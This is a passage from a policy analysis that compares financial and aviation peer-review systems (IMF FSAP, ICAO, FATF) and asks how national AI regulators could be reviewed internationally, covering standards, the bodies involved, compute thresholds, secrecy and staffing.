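| What the public sees | All the reports | Audit reports that identify significant safety concerns | The FSSA, unless the country refuses; detailed papers if the country agrees |
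| What follows a bad result | Possible listing, after which foreign banks charge more and delay payments | Other countries may restrict the country's airlines | Advice that the country may ignore, with follow-up in later IMF reports |

FSB members have promised to publish the detailed assessments of how well they meet international standards, according to the FSB's *Leading by Example*. This narrows the gap in publication, but only for FSB members and only when a graded assessment takes place.

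ICAO's audits are a particularly close parallel for reviewing AI regulators because they examine regulators rather than companies. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain in Microsoft's collection that the auditors check a country's aviation laws and regulations, while national authorities remain responsible for airlines and airports. ICAO has 193 member states but cannot enforce its standards. Other governments impose any penalties, and some also make their own assessments.

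Mexico received such a penalty in May 2021, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded that the country did not meet ICAO standards and moved it to the lower of the agency's two categories. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could not sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. The FAA gave Mexico's aviation authority technical help and restored the higher rating in September 2023.

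Mexican airlines suffered for their regulator's failings, which seems unfair but gave them a strong reason to want a better regulator. An FSAP puts no such pressure on banks. A bank whose supervisor gets a poor grade can usually carry on as before, and may even prefer a weak supervisor.

### Why a listing hurts more than advice

Since 2010, the FATF has published "grey" and "black" lists of countries that fall short of its standards, updating them three times a year. The lists officially carry no coercive force, but according to Morse, foreign banks typically respond by charging clients from listed countries more and processing their transactions more slowly. She judges this market pressure extremely effective at getting countries to comply.

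Much of the pressure on listed countries comes from private banks acting for their own reasons, so governments do not have to agree on a punishment. A bank's compliance department can also look up a country on a list in seconds, whereas an FSSA contains many recommendations of varying importance and no pass mark. The IMF's worry about alarming markets would not apply to a list of weak AI regulators, although such a list might show developers where the rules were easiest to avoid.

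The FATF's method would be hard to transfer to AI without outside enforcers comparable to banks. Morse notes that outside enforcement works only if the enforcers have clear incentives to punish. Chipmakers and cloud companies have little reason to turn away customers in badly regulated countries, because they earn money from them. This is presumably why Trager and colleagues relied on import and export laws.

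Poorer countries are likely to suffer most from this kind of pressure. Skinner points out that countries differ widely in their capacity and willingness to enforce money laundering rules. A government that lacks trained investigators can therefore end up on a list and then face higher banking costs while it tries to hire them. Importers and families who receive money from abroad would probably bear some of those costs. Poorer countries also have less say over the rules. About 200 economies have adopted the FATF's standards, but it has only about 40 members, and Morse warns that such networks can become clubs that exclude developing countries.

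A trade ban on uncertified AI could do similar damage. A country with no advanced AI developers might lose access to chips because it had not built an AI regulator. The IAIO's monitoring service would help, and so would exempting countries where nobody trains frontier models. The IMF similarly requires assessments only of systemically important financial sectors.

### Accountability and soft law

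Skinner's main concern is democratic accountability. The FSB, the Basel Committee and the FATF operate through "soft law", meaning standards that have no binding legal force but often become national law. National officials set up these bodies by agreement among themselves, without authorization from their legislatures. The public can rarely find out who sits in the working groups that draft the standards, and Skinner argues that this secrecy makes it easier for special interests to capture the process.

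Skinner also acknowledges that soft-law bodies can adapt more quickly than formal institutions, and that a realist might prefer any coordination to none. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee agreed on tougher bank standards within about two years, without amending a treaty. National lawmaking still provides a check. In the United States, regulators must publish a draft rule and take public comments before a Basel standard can bind any bank, and they were still finishing this work in 2024. But Skinner thinks soft law cannot go far beyond what legislatures and the public will accept, and that stricter standards will face more questions about their legitimacy.

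These objections apply less strongly to the IMF, which Skinner herself contrasts with the soft-law bodies. Its powers come from a treaty, and member governments oversee the FSAP through the Executive Board. Under its transparency and archives policies, the IMF makes public the Board's minutes, which include a lightly edited transcript of the discussion. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how governments argued over the FSAP than about how a Basel working group chose its wording.

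Even with the treaty, the IMF Board made assessments compulsory in 2010 without asking national parliaments, and its directors answer to governments, some of which have far more votes than others. The reassuring reports before 2008 suggest that capture is also still possible.

The FSAP also takes its standards from soft law, such as the Basel Core Principles, so it inherits the accountability problem that Skinner describes. A treaty-based reviewer of AI regulators would have the same problem if regulators and AI companies wrote its standards in private.

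## What a review of AI oversight would need, and what exists by late 2026

An IMF team that assesses a bank supervisor has an agreed standard to grade it against and years of files to read. In 47 jurisdictions, the government also has to receive the team. In December 2026, no government would have to receive a team reviewing AI oversight. The team would find a few sentences of law on how to run an oversight body, and several young organizations with very different powers.

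### Standards for regulators

Most international texts on AI address developers. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" AI systems but does not define either word technically. Since 2025, the OECD, a policy organization of mostly rich democracies, has collected and published developers' own accounts of how they follow the code. Because these accounts cover developers, an assessor could not use them to find out, for example, whether a minister can dismiss the head of a country's AI regulator.

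Government institutes that test advanced AI models formed an international network in 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that the network does not set standards but could build agreement on good practice. They also listed information that members could share at little risk, including how each country had set up its institute. Comparing these arrangements would be a sensible start for a standard on oversight bodies.

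Two legal texts do set requirements for the authorities. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that countries began signing in 2024, requires oversight bodies to act independently and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The EU's AI Act, as adopted that year, has similar requirements for national authorities and obliges governments to report every two years on whether those authorities have enough money and staff. Both texts cover many of the same topics as Principle 2 of the Basel Core Principles, but they lack the detailed criteria that help an assessor choose a grade. The OECD's 2014 principles on the governance of regulators could supply some of that detail. They cover undue influence, funding and accountability in any field, and the OECD has drawn on them to review individual regulators that requested it.

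An AI standard would need some additions, above all on access to models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outside evaluators now get access at a company's discretion, under a nondisclosure agreement and one release at a time. A standard could require guaranteed access, including to unreleased models that a developer uses internally. It could also restrict staff from moving between the regulator and the companies, which increasingly employ the people able to test these models.

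The quality of a regulator's tests would be much harder to grade than its independence. If a supervisor lets a bank operate with 6 percent capital, anyone can see that the bank is below the 8 percent minimum. There is no comparable agreed limit on how much help a model may give to someone building a biological weapon. Nguyen and colleagues write that frontier testing has no settled science, that models outgrow benchmarks, and that a one-time certificate fails when the system keeps changing. For the first few years, assessors could reasonably grade the law, budget and staffing, and describe the testing without grading it.

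The four "guardrails" that the British government wants other countries to accept all concern developers and their models. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international AI standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Basel Committee also wrote rules for firms before it wrote rules for supervisors, agreeing on capital requirements in 1988 and on its principles for supervisors in 1997.

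### The bodies an assessor would visit

| | What an assessor could examine | What would be hard to examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Its legal powers, staff and files on developers | Its independence from the rest of the European Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its budget, test reports and agreements with developers | Models that developers chose not to submit |
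| Proposed US standards body | Its board, funding and supervision by the government | Classified findings |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Its published rules and approval procedures | Instructions from the Communist Party |

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. Models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train face extra duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. An assessor could pick a developer and follow its correspondence with the Office. The training figures would also be worth checking, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States had all relied on figures from developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

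Britain's institute tests models before release if developers agree, but has no statutory power to require it. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). But Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for such a law. The institute therefore has no statutory testing powers for an assessor to grade, but an assessor could still ask which models the institute had wanted to test and had not received.

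In the United States, technology executives agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety in September 2026. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a more permanent arrangement, a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

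Nguyen and colleagues consider the FINRA model reasonable but worry about how it is funded. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before 2008. They propose spending industry money on shared testing equipment and not on writing standards. They would also tie each company's commitment to provide funding to its commitment to provide access, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

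A review of this industry body would also have to cover the government agency above it, because a good grade for the body would mean little if the agency simply accepted whatever the body reported. Financial assessors are used to this, since the international standard for securities supervision requires the public regulator to oversee any self-regulatory organization it relies on.

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has since 2023 required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Much of its work concerns political content, which a safety review would need to separate from its work on dangerous capabilities. It is also an office of the Communist Party, so it would almost certainly score poorly on a principle of independence from politics. But China eventually accepted IMF assessments of its financial supervisors, and the rest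 of a review could still be useful despite a low grade on one principle.

### No equivalent of Article IV

No AI treaty gives an international body a basis for review comparable to the one Article IV gave the IMF. Parties to the Council of Europe convention must report on what they have done to implement it, but they write these reports themselves, and the treaty does not provide for anyone to check a regulator's files.

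The diplomatic texts of November 2026 do not fill the gap. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) gives a fuller list, which includes independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that companies must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The framework he proposed could include reviews of national regulators, but those reviews would have to be added.

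The Paris Call, a declaration that nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, relies heavily on national regulators. Signatories promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognized, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation by third parties. The declaration provides no way to check whether an authority is competent (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It commits signatories to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format, which would help a later reviewer compare what different countries test. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth.

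Neither the United States nor China was among the first governments to sign. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had joined, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain market access. This is similar to the trade pressure in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, but Macron would use it to get companies to accept the principles, without any review of regulators.

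A political promise through the G20 looks more realistic than a treaty. G20 members' earlier promise to undergo FSAPs worked fairly well without legal force. Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November 2027 summit. Britain will not set out its full priorities for the presidency until after the Miami summit, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so there is still time to add a commitment to outside reviews.

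The United States is probably the largest obstacle. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". A review that only gives advice would restrain American companies much less than a license or a treaty limit. But the FSAP only gave advice too, and the United States stayed out of it for ten years.

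### An illustrative list of systemic AI jurisdictions

If governments wanted to require reviews only for countries whose AI matters most to other countries, they would need a way to choose them. The obvious measure is the amount of computation used to train a country's largest model, since regulators already use it. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) active for each token (piece of text), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data.

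The example below, which is only an illustration, applies this estimate to four models from 2023 to 2025 whose developers published the necessary figures. None of them is at the frontier in late 2026, and the leading companies mostly keep such figures secret.

| Jurisdiction and model | Active parameters | Pieces of training text | Calculations | Listed at 10^24? | Listed at 3.5 × 10^24? | Listed at 10^25? |
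|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland: Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates: Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| China: DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |

All four jurisdictions are on the list at the lowest threshold, which Trager and colleagues used in their licensing example. Only the United States remains at the EU's threshold of 10^25. The result is oddest at the middle threshold, which keeps Switzerland, whose public universities built Apertus for research, and drops China. DeepSeek's model had far more influence abroad than Apertus, but it used less computation because only a small part of it is active at a time.

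Any fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. Ansari reports that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, computation starting at DeepSeek-V3's level would pass 10^25 operations in about ten months, and a list that governments revised every five years would be wrong for most of that time.

The IMF's approach suggests that it would be better to select countries for review by how much harm their failures could do elsewhere. For AI, this might be measured by how many people and companies abroad depend on each country's models, and how much computing power its data centers rent to foreign developers. The United States and China would be on almost any list based on these measures. Britain is a harder case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the rules would have to settle which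 government is responsible for its models.

Most of the countries that could suffer from a weak regulator would not be on the list. At the UN's Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often get no say in the rules that affect them. These countries would still benefit from reading the reviews, provided the reviewed governments could not block publication as they can with an FSSA. Some would also want help with their own institutions. Participants in Bridgetown called for stronger bodies to manage AI risks, particularly in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Voluntary reviews could meet that demand, much as the World Bank's half of the FSAP does.

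### Five-year reviews of a fast-moving field

If the computation used for frontier models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about a thousandfold between two reviews five years apart. Caprio thought the FSAP's risk findings would stay valid for two years at most, and in that time computation would grow sixteenfold. A review of whether a regulator's tests suited the latest models could be out of date before the government published it.

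Findings about law and independence should last longer, but AI law has been less stable than banking law. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so a team that assessed the American system in 2024 would have graded rules that soon no longer applied.

It would help to have shorter reviews, in which a team examines a single subject, such as access to unreleased models, in every listed jurisdiction in the same year. The FSB's peer reviews already cover only a few topics at a time. Between full reviews, each oversight body could report once a year on its budget, its technical staff, changes in its powers and any requests that developers refused. Somebody outside the body would need to check these reports against documents, and the check should have its own deadline so that it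 does not lapse, as the follow-up to FSAPs often does. A serious incident or a new law could bring the next full review forward.

### Secrets that reviewers would have to handle

FSAP teams conceal the identities of individual institutions by calling them "Bank A" and "Bank B", but this would not hide much in AI because a country may have only one or two frontier developers. Readers would identify "Developer A" immediately.

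Some of the information would also be more dangerous to share than a bank's balance sheet. Adan and colleagues expect safety institutes to withhold details of how a model works and techniques for drawing out its full capabilities, because rivals could use them to build stronger systems. They add that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results widely. Governments might also refuse to share findings on cyberattacks with countries outside their intelligence partnerships. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

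Reviewers could do much of their work without these secrets. They would need to know when the regulator learned of a problem, what it asked the developer to do, and whether the developer did it. They would rarely need the model itself or instructions for making it do something harmful. When they did need secret material, they could follow Nguyen and colleagues' plan for the American body, which separates public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of capabilities. A review could similarly have a public report and a confidential annex, with the most sensitive files open only to reviewers whom the host government had cleared.

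Too much could end up in the annex. Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A government could do the same to an embarrassing review and cite national security. One safeguard would be to always publish the grades and a list of the subjects on which the reviewers did not get the files they asked for.

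### Who could do the reviews

The workload would be modest. Fully reviewing each of the network's ten original members every five years would mean two reviews a year, or about eight staff-years annually at the 4.1 staff-years that the IMF spends on a large financial system. Recruiting qualified reviewers would be harder than funding them. For the FSAP, the IMF can borrow specialists from central banks and supervisors all over the world, but few governments employ anyone who can judge a test of a frontier model, and many of the other experts work for the developers.

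Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, which would help with staffing. But the institute would have conflicts of interest as a reviewer, because it is drafting standards, may assess foreign bodies it has advised, and would itself be due for review.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) already works on frontier AI, but as a threat to the financial system. According to an FSB (2026) press release, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers in August 2026 about the effect of frontier models on cyber risk, and the board was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". The FSB's members are financial authorities, who could teach an AI review body how to run a peer review but are not the right people to judge whether a regulator tests models properly.

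The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, compared ways to host the network's secretariat in *Safer together* (2024). If members took turns hosting it, no country would dominate, but the secretariat could lose experience and change priorities at each handover. A permanent office in one country would be more stable, but other members might suspect it of bias. An international organization such as the UN or the OECD would offer more legitimacy, legal immunity and regular funding, but its procedures would be slower and it might focus less on frontier risks.

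An international organization seems the best of these choices, because slow procedures matter less for reviewing regulators than for responding to an incident. The OECD has already reviewed regulators in other fields. China is not an OECD member, and Adan and colleagues thought the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government to the institutes' network. But the FATF, whose members include both China and the United States, has its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. An AI review body could likewise have its secretariat there and choose its own members.
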